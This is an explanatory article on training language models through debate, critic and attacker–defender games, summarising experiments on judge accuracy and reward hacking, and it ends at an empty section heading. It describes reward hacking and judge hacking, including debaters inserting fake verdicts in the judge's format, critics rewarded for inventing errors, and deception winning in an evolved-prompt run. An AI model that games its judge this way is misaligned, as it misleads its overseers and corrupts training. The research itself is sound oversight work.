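# Adversarial training between language models: debaters, critics, attackers and judges

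## What adversarial training between language models involves

Adversarial training between language models is a family of methods in which models improve by competing with each other. One model may propose a solution while another looks for mistakes in it, two models may argue opposite sides of a question, or one may try to provoke the other into misbehaving. A judge or an automatic check scores the contest, and a training algorithm adjusts the models to do more of what scored well.

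Most of the interest in these methods comes from AI safety. Developers train models largely by grading their outputs, and grading becomes unreliable once a model's work is too long or too difficult for the grader to check. An opponent as capable as the model could show the grader where to look. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to debate each other and letting a person decide who won. Later experiments build on this proposal. The paper was mostly theory, with one small experiment on images of handwritten digits. Experiments that train large language models this way came years later, and several date from 2026.

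### Policies, roles and rewards

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. It needs a policy, a rule giving the probability of each possible action in each situation, and a reward, a number scoring the result. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as the simplest case. The situation is the room temperature, the action is switching the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random, but after many rounds it settles on heating the room when it is cold. With a language model, the situation is a prompt, the action is the whole response, and the policy is the model.

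In a contest between models, the generator (called the proposer, the prover or Alice in some papers) produces an answer, and the critic, sometimes called Bob, argues against it. The judge is the model or person whose verdict sets the reward. Any model that argues before a judge is a debater. Judges are usually frozen, meaning training doesn't update them.

The generator and the critic can be two models with separate weights (the numbers inside a network that training adjusts) or a single model that plays both roles under different prompts. In the Google DeepMind study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a single model and spent roughly half of each training batch on each role. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdict serves as the reward.) This is self-play, in which a model's opponent is itself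 or a copy that is also in training. Irving and colleagues liked shared weights because debate needs well-matched players. A much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent fails to refute. Kenton and colleagues point out that learning one role may interfere with learning the other when the weights are shared, though separate weights would double the memory that the models take up.

In a judged contest the players typically split a fixed reward, so one player's gain is the other's loss. This is called a constant-sum reward. Kenton and colleagues asked the judge for eight independent verdicts on each exchange. The generator earned r, the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic earned 1 − r. If six verdicts favoured the generator, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25.

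A raw reward is hard to learn from, because 0.75 may be a poor result on an easy problem and an excellent one on a hard problem. Many training algorithms therefore sample a group of responses to the same prompt and compare them with each other. The group-relative advantage of a response is its reward minus the mean reward of its group:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$ and $G$ is the number of responses in the group. Suppose four answers to one problem earn 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Their mean is 0.5, so their advantages are +0.5, +0.25, −0.25 and −0.5, and training makes the better two likelier and the worse two less likely. The standard form of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the best-known algorithm of this type, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Lambert describes a variant that only subtracts the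 mean.

When every response in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that, when rewards are 0 or 1, this biases the advantages in the groups the model does learn from. If a model solves a problem one time in twenty and the algorithm samples eight answers, about two groups in three contain no correct answer and provide no training signal. In any group that does provide one, at least one of the eight answers is correct, so the group mean overstates the model's success rate and correct answers get too little credit. On easy problems, the group mean understates the success rate and wrong answers get too small a penalty.

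Judges' verdicts enter the same calculation. If a critic persuades the judge to reject every answer in a group outright, the generator learns nothing from that group, however much the answers differed in quality.

### Three designs

In a judged debate, the judge reads an exchange of arguments and gives a verdict. In the 2018 proposal, each debater states its own answer. Other setups assign the sides. For example, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives each model one of two opposing statements to defend for three rounds and forbids it to concede. In a generator–critic game, only the generator chooses a position, and the critic attacks it. Such a game is mainly meant to improve generator accuracy, the share of the generator's answers that are correct.

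An attacker–defender game tests how a model behaves more than whether its claims are true. The attacker writes prompts meant to draw out harmful or forbidden output, the defender responds, and a classifier or judge model decides whether the defender produced such output. The aim is to train a defender that resists attacks, and the attacker is mostly useful as a source of new attacks that keep pace with the defender's improvement. A defender could win every round by refusing every request, so the reward also has to penalize refusals of harmless requests.

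Some researchers train models on discussions that seek agreement. The models exchange answers, read each other's reasoning and revise. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) describes a way to train models before they take part in such discussions. A single model answers each problem several times on its own and earns +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. The method drops problems on which every response earned the same reward. The remaining problems have conflicting answers, and the model learns to tell the good ones from the bad. The method uses disagreement, but no player gains from another's loss. It rewards answers that match known ones rather than agreement, because two models can easily agree on something false.

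Much of the literature on "debate" involves no training. Models exchange arguments while answering a question, a judge or a vote settles the final answer, and the models themselves do not change. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which this kind of debate did no better on reasoning problems than a majority vote over the same number of responses. When debate is used for training, the arguing can stop once training ends. Irving and colleagues have the trained system state its answer without an opponent or a judge.

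Results from untrained debaters, whether good or bad, are weak evidence about what trained ones will do. A model that has not been trained to debate has had no practice at winning over its judge. Training repeats the game many thousands of times and reinforces whatever wins, which may include tricks that the original model would almost never have tried.

### The argument for honest debate

In the 2018 paper's game, two debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides who gave the most useful true information, and the winner's gain equals the loser's loss.

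The argument assumes that judging a finished debate is easier than answering the question. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with someone deciding where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The traveller only has to compare two destinations and settle one fact about passports, rather than consider every destination in the world. All the possible arguments and replies form an enormous tree, and a debate follows one path through it. If both players choose their moves well, that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur who cannot evaluate a single move in a professional game of Go can still tell from the final score who was stronger.

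The most important premise is what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat it as an empirical question to be tested in each setting, but they give an example where it clearly holds. Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below some huge number, far too many for the judge to count. Bob makes her split her total into one count for the lower half of the range and one for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must also be wrong, and Bob identifies it. Alice then splits that count in the same way, and so on.

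For example, there are 25 primes below 100, 15 of them below 50. Suppose Alice says there are 26 below 100. She can split her total into 15 and 11, 16 and 10, or any other pair that adds up to 26, but at least one of the two counts must be wrong. After about seven rounds of halving, she has to make a false claim about whether one particular number is prime, and the judge checks that number. The judge only has to do addition and one primality test. For numbers a thousand binary digits long, the procedure would take about a thousand rounds, whereas no computer could finish counting the primes directly.

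Given both premises, honesty is the best strategy for players who make no mistakes, because a liar loses to the best possible opponent. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing strategy alone, both players would tell the truth as convincingly as they can. For this to work as a training method, self-play must also find such an equilibrium, or something close to it, and stay there.

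No player in this game has to lie, which Irving and colleagues count among its strengths. Many later experiments lack this property. A debater assigned the wrong side has to defend a falsehood, and a critic whose reward is 1 − r gains whenever the judge scores the answer lower, even when the answer is right. The 2018 argument still gives some hope that a correct answer will survive the attack, which may be enough for training the generator, but it gives no reason to expect such a critic to make honest statements.

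#### The complexity analogy

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with an analogy from computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a fast, reliable algorithm whose running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. Then they ask which questions this judge can settle with help from players of unlimited ability.

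On its own, the judge can settle problems in the class P. With one prover who supplies evidence to check, it can settle problems in NP. For example, filling in a large Sudoku grid may take an enormous search, but checking a completed one is quick. Adding an opponent lets the judge settle still more problems. If the best opponent has no successful reply to a claim, then no reply works, so the judge can learn something about all the possible replies without looking at each of them.

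| Moves before the verdict | When the answer is "yes" | Complexity class | Rough counterpart in machine learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | The judge's own check passes | P | Supervised learning |
| One | Alice has a move that makes the check pass | NP | Reinforcement learning with one agent |
| Two | Alice has a move that makes the check pass whatever Bob replies | Σ₂P | Two-round games |
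| A number that grows polynomially with the question | Alice has a winning strategy | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and the prime-counting problem. Computer scientists widely believe, though they have not proved, that PSPACE is much larger than NP. If they are right, two competing provers can convince a limited judge of far more than one prover can. The hope is that debate could similarly let a person of ordinary ability supervise much more capable systems.

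#### What the analogy assumes

Real judges are less reliable than the judge in the theorem, which applies its check without error or prejudice. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. Judge models also have biases, such as favouring longer arguments. It is also unclear whether a person can reliably check one step of an argument that uses many unfamiliar concepts. Many real questions require weighing several pieces of evidence together, while a debate examines one of them in depth. Irving and colleagues suggest that a debater could summarise all the evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of it, but they are unsure whether that works outside cases as simple as addition.

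The theorem also assumes optimal play, which no trained system will reach. Irving and colleagues hope that near-optimal play would be nearly honest, but concede that this is "far from a solid argument". Later theorists identified a specific obstacle, obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater hides an error in an argument so large that the honest debater cannot find it. Training might also cycle. Both debaters could become honest and, without practice, lose the skill of exposing lies, so that whichever one started lying again would win. Keeping a pool of opponents from earlier stages of training sometimes prevents this.

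A more basic worry is that rewarding a model for convincing people sounds like training it to deceive them. Irving and colleagues admit that the idea is uncomfortable. They considered rewarding both debaters whenever both seem honest, but rejected this because the two could then collude on a consistent set of lies. Debate instead guards against deception by rewarding each debater for exposing the other's lies. They add that an ordinary reinforcement learner with no opponent can also learn to fool its reward function. That is fair, but it only shows that the usual alternative has the same problem.

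### Expected floors and ceilings

Experimenters test whether an opponent helps by removing it. In consultancy, one model argues to the judge without an opponent. If the experiment assigns sides, this consultant may have to argue for a wrong answer. In a generator–critic experiment, removing the critic leaves ordinary RLAIF, in which the generator answers and the judge's verdict is the reward. Either condition serves as a baseline that debate should beat if an adversary helps.

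Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's preferences supply the reward. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field that is separate from Lambert's book, RLAIF can match RLHF on summarisation and dialogue at much lower cost, but it raises many of the same concerns. The central concern is how closely the model's preferences match those of the people it stands in for, and how any mismatch affects later training.

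Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which checks each answer against a known solution, is the expected upper limit for debate training. Its reward is exactly the accuracy that experimenters care about, so training with a judge that sometimes errs should not do better. Debate is meant for tasks that have no answer key, such as open-ended research or long summaries. Experimenters test it on mathematics because they can withhold the solutions during debate training and use them afterwards to check which answers were right.

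Researchers can report the share of the gap between floor and ceiling that debate recovers, which is debate's accuracy minus the floor, divided by the ceiling minus the floor. If the floor is 60% accuracy, the ceiling is 80% and debate reaches 70%, debate has recovered half of the gap. The share is only informative when the gap is wide. A judge who is almost always right gives nearly the same rewards as an answer key, so the floor and ceiling are nearly equal and adding an opponent can barely improve accuracy. This is one reason to choose a judge that is weaker than the debaters. The other is that a weak judge of strong debaters resembles people supervising systems more capable than themselves, a situation that worries safety researchers.

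### Reward hacking and how to measure it

Reward hacking happens when a policy learns to exploit systematic errors in its reward signal. When that signal is a judge's verdict, this is called judge hacking, and the model wins more verdicts by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of by being right. Researchers cannot detect it from the reward alone, because the reward rises whether a generator is getting better at mathematics or at bluffing.

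Kenton and colleagues therefore track how well the judge's verdicts match the truth, and they count a decline in that match over training as reward hacking. Their measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It sorts the verdicts into four counts: true positives (TP) are correct answers that the judge accepts, false positives (FP) are wrong answers it accepts, true negatives (TN) are wrong answers it rejects, and false negatives (FN) are correct answers it rejects. Then

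$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{N_{\text{accepted}} \times N_{\text{correct}} \times N_{\text{wrong}} \times N_{\text{rejected}}}}$$

where each N is a total: the judge accepts TP + FP answers and rejects TN + FN, while TP + FN answers are in fact correct and TN + FP are wrong.

The coefficient is 1 when every verdict is right, about 0 when the verdicts carry no information, and −1 when every verdict is wrong.

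In a hypothetical run, the generator writes 100 answers, of which 70 are correct. Early in training, the judge accepts 63 of the correct answers and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. Later, the generator still gets 70 right but has learned to make its answers sound more confident, and the judge accepts 69 correct answers and 27 wrong ones.

| | Early | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers accepted (TP) | 63 | 69 |
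| Correct answers rejected (FN) | 7 | 1 |
| Wrong answers accepted (FP) | 9 | 27 |
| Wrong answers rejected (TN) | 21 | 3 |
| Generator's average reward | 72% | 96% |
| Generator accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 72% |
| MCC | 0.61 | 0.20 |

For the early column, the numerator is 63 × 21 − 9 × 7 = 1,260 and the denominator is the square root of 72 × 70 × 30 × 28, about 2,058, which gives 0.61. The later column gives 180 divided by about 898, or 0.20. The reward has climbed by 24 points, although the generator is no better at the task. Judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, also falls, to 72%, but a judge that accepted everything would score 70% on this set. The MCC shows much more clearly than accuracy that the later verdicts barely separate right from wrong.

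The coefficient also falls when the critic does the hacking. Suppose the critic leads the judge to accept only 20 of the 70 correct answers and 2 of the 30 wrong ones. The generator's reward drops to 22%, the critic's rises to 78%, and the MCC is about 0.24.

MCC can also fall without hacking. Suppose a judge's error rates stay fixed, so that it always accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, as in the early column. If the generator improves until 95% of its answers are correct, the judge's MCC drops from 0.61 to about 0.39 because few wrong answers remain. One therefore has to read MCC alongside generator accuracy. If MCC falls while reward rises and accuracy stalls or drops, hacking is by far the more likely explanation.

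## Debates over reading comprehension questions

In the first experiments that trained language models to debate, researchers assigned each debater one of two answers to defend and rewarded it for persuading the judge. Because the debaters did not choose their answers, the researchers measured the judge's accuracy.

The questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them old science-fiction stories. For the debates, researchers kept only the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer to each question. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge saw only the question, the two answers and the debaters' arguments, including any passages they quoted. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story, and the researchers instructed the judge to trust only verified quotations.

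A debater can make a decent case for a wrong answer using only genuine quotations. One question, for example, is about where a character called Dan took another character, Blote, in a flying machine. The choices are a time machine factory and a prison, and the prison is correct. The debater for the factory quoted a scene in which Dan looks through a directory, finds "Time, Incorporated" and says that it makes time machines. The debater for the prison quoted Dan remarking that "this is where they do time" as the machine passes through a barred door, but the program marked that quotation as unverified.

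### Training the debaters and the judge together

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes training versions of Claude 2, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. Each debate lasted one turn, with a single model writing the arguments for both answers and no chance for rebuttal. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, the models had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds.

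The judge read both arguments and gave each answer a probability. The rewards were the log-odds of its verdict:

$$r_A = \ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}, \qquad r_B = -r_A$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the two answers. If the judge gave answer A 80% and answer B 20%, the argument for A earned about 1.39 and the argument for B lost the same amount.

In initial experiments with a judge that was not being trained, the debater learned a stylistic trick that worked well on the judge. When arguing for a wrong answer, it first granted that the correct answer might look right at first glance, then claimed that a closer look favoured the other one. Radhakrishnan then trained the judge in parallel with the debater to predict the correct answer from the two arguments, and the trick was no longer a problem.

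On 500 questions held back from training, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A "blind" judge, trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments, stayed at about 67%. The arguments therefore added about 6 points to the judge's accuracy at the start and 11 at the end. The blind judge still beat the 50% expected from guessing, so the wording of the questions and answers must reveal a fair amount about which answer is right.

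The debaters also improved, with later versions beating earlier ones. Radhakrishnan measured this with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, but found no strong relation between the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy. The accuracy figures pool debates between debaters of all strengths, so the gain of 4.6 points came from training the judge, not the debaters. He suspected that the models were not yet capable enough for better debaters to improve the judge's accuracy.

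Training the judge this way also requires an answer key, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. Radhakrishnan suggested training the judge on tasks with known answers, freezing it, and then using it on a new task, but these runs did not test that.

### Better arguments without training

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found the relation that Radhakrishnan had looked for, without training the debaters. They instead used best-of-N, a substitute that takes less compute, in which a model generates N outputs and only the highest-scoring one is kept. In their main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and a model standing in for the judge picked the most persuasive. Debates ran for three rounds. Consultants defended the correct answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

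| Condition | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also ran a tournament between 20 debaters of different strengths. Debaters did better when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their rating. When two copies of the same debater argued against each other, judges were more accurate if the debater was stronger. But more persuasive consultants led to less accurate verdicts.

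The result for consultants is less informative than it looks. If the judge believes a share $a_c$ of the consultants who defend correct answers and a share $a_w$ of those who defend wrong ones, then

$$\text{judge accuracy} = \frac{a_c + (1 - a_w)}{2}$$

Consultants argue for the correct answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with them has an accuracy of 50%. According to a later paper by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, the judge in these experiments agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. A judge that agrees 90% of the time can be right at most 60% of the time, even if it is correct whenever it disagrees. Making consultants more persuasive to such a gullible judge will almost automatically make it less accurate.

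### Training debaters against a frozen judge

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tested whether the benefit persists when models are trained to debate. In the first of two turns, each debater argued for its assigned answer without seeing the other's speech. In the second, each could read both opening speeches and reply.

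Arnesen and colleagues first trained the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, to be less easily persuaded. Before training, it was overconfident and agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although only half of them were defending the correct answer. They fine-tuned it on about 1,600 transcripts of earlier debates and consultancies, using human judges' verdicts and confidence levels as labels. About 10% of those verdicts were wrong, but the trained judge was more accurate and much better calibrated, meaning that when it was 70% confident, it was right about 70% of the time. They then froze the judge, so it never learned from the debaters it was judging.

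An interim report from the same project, *NYU Debate Training Update* (2024), describes two tricks that exploited the original judge. The judge's error rate rose by 10 percentage points when the debater with the wrong answer began and ended its speech by restating the question together with that answer. The error rate rose by a similar amount when the debater ended its speech with a fake verdict in the judge's own output format. Neither trick worked on the fine-tuned judge.

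#### Learning from pairs of speeches

The debaters started as Llama 3 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta. Arnesen and colleagues first trained it to imitate debate speeches by people and by GPT-4-Turbo. They then used a modified form of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. The quantity behind it is how much likelier a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has become during training, on a logarithmic scale:

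$$g(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the starting model gave it. If $y_w$ is the better response in a pair and $y_l$ the worse one, standard DPO maximises the average of

$$\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_w) - g(y_l)]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The objective rises when the better response gains more than the worse one. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point.

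Standard DPO only uses the information that one response is better. Two speeches that leave the judge 80% and 60% confident count the same as two that leave it 62% and 60% confident. Arnesen and colleagues instead turned the judge's confidence into a target probability that speech $y_0$ is better than speech $y_1$:

$$P = \sigma\big(\gamma r_0 - \gamma r_1\big)$$

where $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the judge's average confidence in the debater's side after each speech, and $\gamma$ was 7 for debate. The target is about 0.80 for the first pair above and 0.53 for the second. Let $P_\theta$ be the model's own version of this probability, which is the $\sigma(\ldots)$ expression in the standard objective with $y_0$ and $y_1$ in place of $y_w$ and $y_l$. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the two:

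$$-P\log P_\theta - (1-P)\log(1-P_\theta)$$

Using the judge's confidence in training pushes the model strongly towards a speech that did much better and only slightly towards one that did a little better. A small extra term directly encourages the better speech. In a trial round of training, using the judge's confidence this way produced stronger debaters than standard DPO.

To get the pairs, Arnesen and colleagues had one debater write two versions of each speech. Its two opening speeches start two separate debates, and in each it writes two versions of its second speech, so one question produces four transcripts and three pairs. The score of a second speech is the judge's confidence at the end of its transcript. An opening speech appears in two transcripts, so its score is the average of the two final confidences. If one opening led to final confidences of 70% and 50% and the other to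 40% and 20%, the openings would score 0.6 and 0.3. The researchers collected 7,512 pairs this way, trained the model on them, and used that model to generate 7,512 more. They then trained the final debater on all the pairs together, starting again from the model trained only by imitation.

#### Did better debaters help the judge?

Arnesen and colleagues then ran a tournament between checkpoints, which are versions of the debater saved at different points in training. Each pair debated every question twice, swapping sides, because some answers are easier to defend. Against the average checkpoint, the imitation-trained model won 31% of its debates and the fully trained model won 67%. When the two debated each other, the fully trained model won 82.5% of the time.

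On 433 questions, with each checkpoint debating a copy of itself, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the imitation-trained ones. The gain is modest, but the debaters had not been rewarded for making the judge accurate, and the judge had not been trained on their speeches.

Consultants trained by the same method also became more persuasive. The judge believed them 36% of the time at the start and about half the time by the end, but its accuracy did not improve. The fully trained debaters quoted about twice as many words from the story as at the start, whereas the consultants tended to quote less, and nearly all the quotations in their second speeches repeated ones from the first. Debaters that did well with the trained judge also did well with an untrained GPT-4o judge (the correlation between their win rates was 0.98). For consultants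 the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the quirks of one judge.

### Evidence or refutation?

In a debate, unlike in consultancy, the judge hears both sides, can compare them directly, and reads each side's reply to the other. Arnesen and colleagues used two further controls to separate the effects of these differences. In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers average the judge's verdicts. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant has seen the other's. Both controls use consultants trained to persuade the judge without an opponent.

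| Condition | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single consultancy | A case for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, separately | 72% |
| Double consultancy | A case for each answer, together | 75% |
| Debate | A case for each answer, with replies | 77% |

Debate beats single consultancy by nine points, and double consultancy, in which neither side answers the other, beats it by seven. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from letting judges see the evidence for both answers. Mistakes in consultancy fit this explanation. In Khan and colleagues' human experiments, judges most often went wrong because they failed to get the key quotations out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites similar findings from an earlier experiment, in which consultants obscured the relevant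 evidence.

In another control with a similar result, Arnesen and colleagues trained separate debaters for one-turn debates, where refutation is impossible. The judge was just as accurate as with two turns. The experiments don't show whether the debaters were bad at refuting each other or the judge made little use of their refutations, and results from an 8-billion-parameter model are not enough to conclude that refutation doesn't matter. Still, refutation is the main reason the 2018 proposal gives for expecting honesty to win, and these experiments show little sign that it helped.

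Having an opponent during training may still help, because a weak speech looks worse beside a good one, which gives the debater a reason to present strong evidence. In a one-turn setting, debate and double consultancy look identical to the judge and differ only in how the models were trained. In the second half of training, judges were more accurate with every debate checkpoint than with any consultancy checkpoint, although the difference was not significant for the final consultancy checkpoint. The interim report had found no difference between the two with other models.

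Debate's two-point advantage over double consultancy was also larger on questions where the imitation-trained debater would have chosen the wrong side itself. Debate led by 65.7% to 62.0% on these questions and by only 82.5% to 82.2% on the rest. This is encouraging, since a supervisor most needs help where the model is wrong, but there were only about 150 such questions.

### The trouble with assigned sides

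In each of these debates, unlike in the 2018 game, one debater has to defend a falsehood and can win only if the judge makes a mistake. Half of the preference pairs in Arnesen and colleagues' training trained the model to argue more convincingly for something untrue. This is a strange way to train a model that is supposed to end up honest, but it guarantees that someone argues for the truth and lets researchers compare how easy the two sides are to defend.

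In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) studied which strategies such debates select for. They kept the model's weights fixed and evolved the prompts that told it how to argue, discarding the weaker half in each generation. The prompts belonged to families such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal. In an example run with a small model, rationality led for most of the 20 generations, but deception overtook it in the last two. Even so, judges were at least as accurate on new questions with prompts selected for persuasion as with prompts selected for helping them find the truth, which suggests that a winning strategy can help the judge without being honest.

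Assigning sides also makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time, which an ordinary model does not do. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) approximated a more realistic case by selecting the transcripts in which a model's assigned answer matched the one it would have chosen. On the reading tasks, the model chose correctly 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate with such a consultant than with a debate. When the model had chosen wrongly, however, judges caught the mistake much more often in a debate. This second result is probably more important for training, because rewarding a model's mistakes reinforces them.

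### The trouble with hidden text

The debaters know more than the judge only because the researchers hide the story from it. Arnesen and colleagues' judge was otherwise a much stronger model than the debaters. The interim report describes informal tests in which weaker models judged these debates poorly. People supervising a very capable AI may instead be able to read everything relevant but unable to follow the reasoning.

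It is also rather unsurprising that debate helps when the text is hidden, because two debaters who quote from a story supply information that the judge would otherwise lack. Khan and colleagues found that judges did even better when debaters could give only quotations, and worse when they could give only arguments. Without a way to verify quotations, a debater could invent a different story that supports its answer. GPT-4-Turbo reached 92.5% accuracy when it could read the story, well above its 76% with debate.

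Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks, some with hidden text and some without. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, did the debating, and four models of different strengths judged. On reading tasks with hidden text, debate gave higher accuracy than letting the judge answer alone, except for the weakest judge. On mathematics, logic and knowledge questions, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, the results were mixed:

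| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, no hidden text |
| --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Worse |

Debate still beat consultancy on these questions, so its measured benefit depends heavily on the baseline. Neither choosing the best of four arguments nor holding three rounds instead of one noticeably improved judge accuracy. Kenton and colleagues regarded both results as mildly bad signs for debate training, but none of their debaters had been trained this way, and they stressed that training might change the results.

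Even a large gain in judge accuracy would not show that debate makes a model better at answering questions. Each debater on QuALITY defended one of two answers supplied by the dataset and never had to produce its own. A model could become much better at presenting evidence for either answer without becoming more likely to give the correct one when asked directly. Kenton and colleagues later trained a model to solve mathematics problems against a critic, with no assigned answers and no hidden text, to test whether its own answers became more accurate.

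## Debate training on mathematics at Google DeepMind

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues trained a single model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, to solve mathematics problems and criticise the solutions. The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for secondary-school students. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that was not updated during training. It had the same information as the debaters, unlike the judges in the reading experiments, so a critique could help it only by making a mistake easier to see.

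The judge model solved 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The generator started training slightly below this level but soon overtook it, so the judge became the weaker model. The experiment imitates a situation that Kenton and colleagues expect, in which developers use current models as judges to train the next generation.

The researchers compared debate with RLAIF, which used the same judge, and with RLVR. In debate and RLAIF, they used the reference answers only to measure the generator's accuracy and the judge's MCC.

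### One training step

The generator first reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends with its final answer. The critic sees the problem and the written solution, also reasons in private, and writes a critique. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. Its prompt tells it to ignore persuasive language and warns that the critic will look for flaws even in a correct solution.

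The generator earns $r$, its share of the judge's eight verdicts, and the critic earns the rest, minus a penalty if the critique is too long:

$$R_{\text{generator}} = r, \qquad R_{\text{critic}} = 1 - r - \lambda \max(0,\, w - L)$$

Here $w$ is the number of words in the critique, $L$ is the limit (50, 100 or 150 words in different runs) and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each extra word. A player that fails to separate its private reasoning from its visible response receives −1 instead.

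To train both roles, the researchers randomly pick either the solution turn or the critique turn for each problem and sample it several times. If they pick the solution, the model writes several solutions, and each gets its own critique and eight verdicts. If they pick the critique, the model writes one solution and several critiques of it. Only the turn with several samples contributes to the update, so each batch is split about evenly between the two roles.

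This procedure can reward the critic for inventing errors. Suppose the solution is correct and the model writes three critiques of it. The first concedes that the answer is right, and the generator wins all eight verdicts. The second objects to an ambiguous phrase and wins one verdict for the critic. The third reports an arithmetic error that doesn't exist and wins two. The critiques earn 0, 0.125 and 0.25, so training makes the invented error more likely and the concession less likely. When the solution is wrong, an accurate critique can earn the full reward, but so can a false one that the judge accepts.

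### Accuracy at the peak and afterwards

| Training method | Peak validation accuracy | After the peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RLAIF | 72.6% | Falls |
| Debate | 74.7% | Holds |
| RLVR | 77.3% | Levels off |

Debate beat RLAIF by about two percentage points, which is 45% of the gap between RLAIF and RLVR:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%$$

The percentage is uncertain because the ceiling comes from a single RLVR run. If the true ceiling were 75.9%, the bottom of that run's 95% interval, the same two points would be about two thirds of the gap.

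The figures pool three runs for RLAIF and four for debate. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. They also located each run's peak on the validation data itself. This may slightly favor debate, because a run that stays near its peak for longer has more chances of a lucky stretch.

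The researchers care more about what happens after the peak. Under RLAIF, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's MCC declined steadily. Under debate, the reward rose less, the MCC held up for much longer and accuracy stayed close to its peak. This matters because finding the peak requires an answer key. A developer who trains a model to summarise long documents has none and would only see the reward going up. That developer could easily train for too long, which would make the model worse under RLAIF but do little harm under debate.

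Slower training may explain some of this stability. The researchers used a learning rate four times lower for debate because training two players at once is less stable. Only half of each batch trained the generator, which also slowed its learning. They did not run RLAIF at the lower rate, so hacking might have needed more steps to appear under debate. This explanation is less likely because accuracy under debate levelled off about 40% of the way through training, above anything the baseline reached, whereas a generator that was only learning more slowly should still have been improving. Running the baseline at the lower rate would still be an obvious check and would take fairly little compute.

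### How the baseline generator fooled the judge

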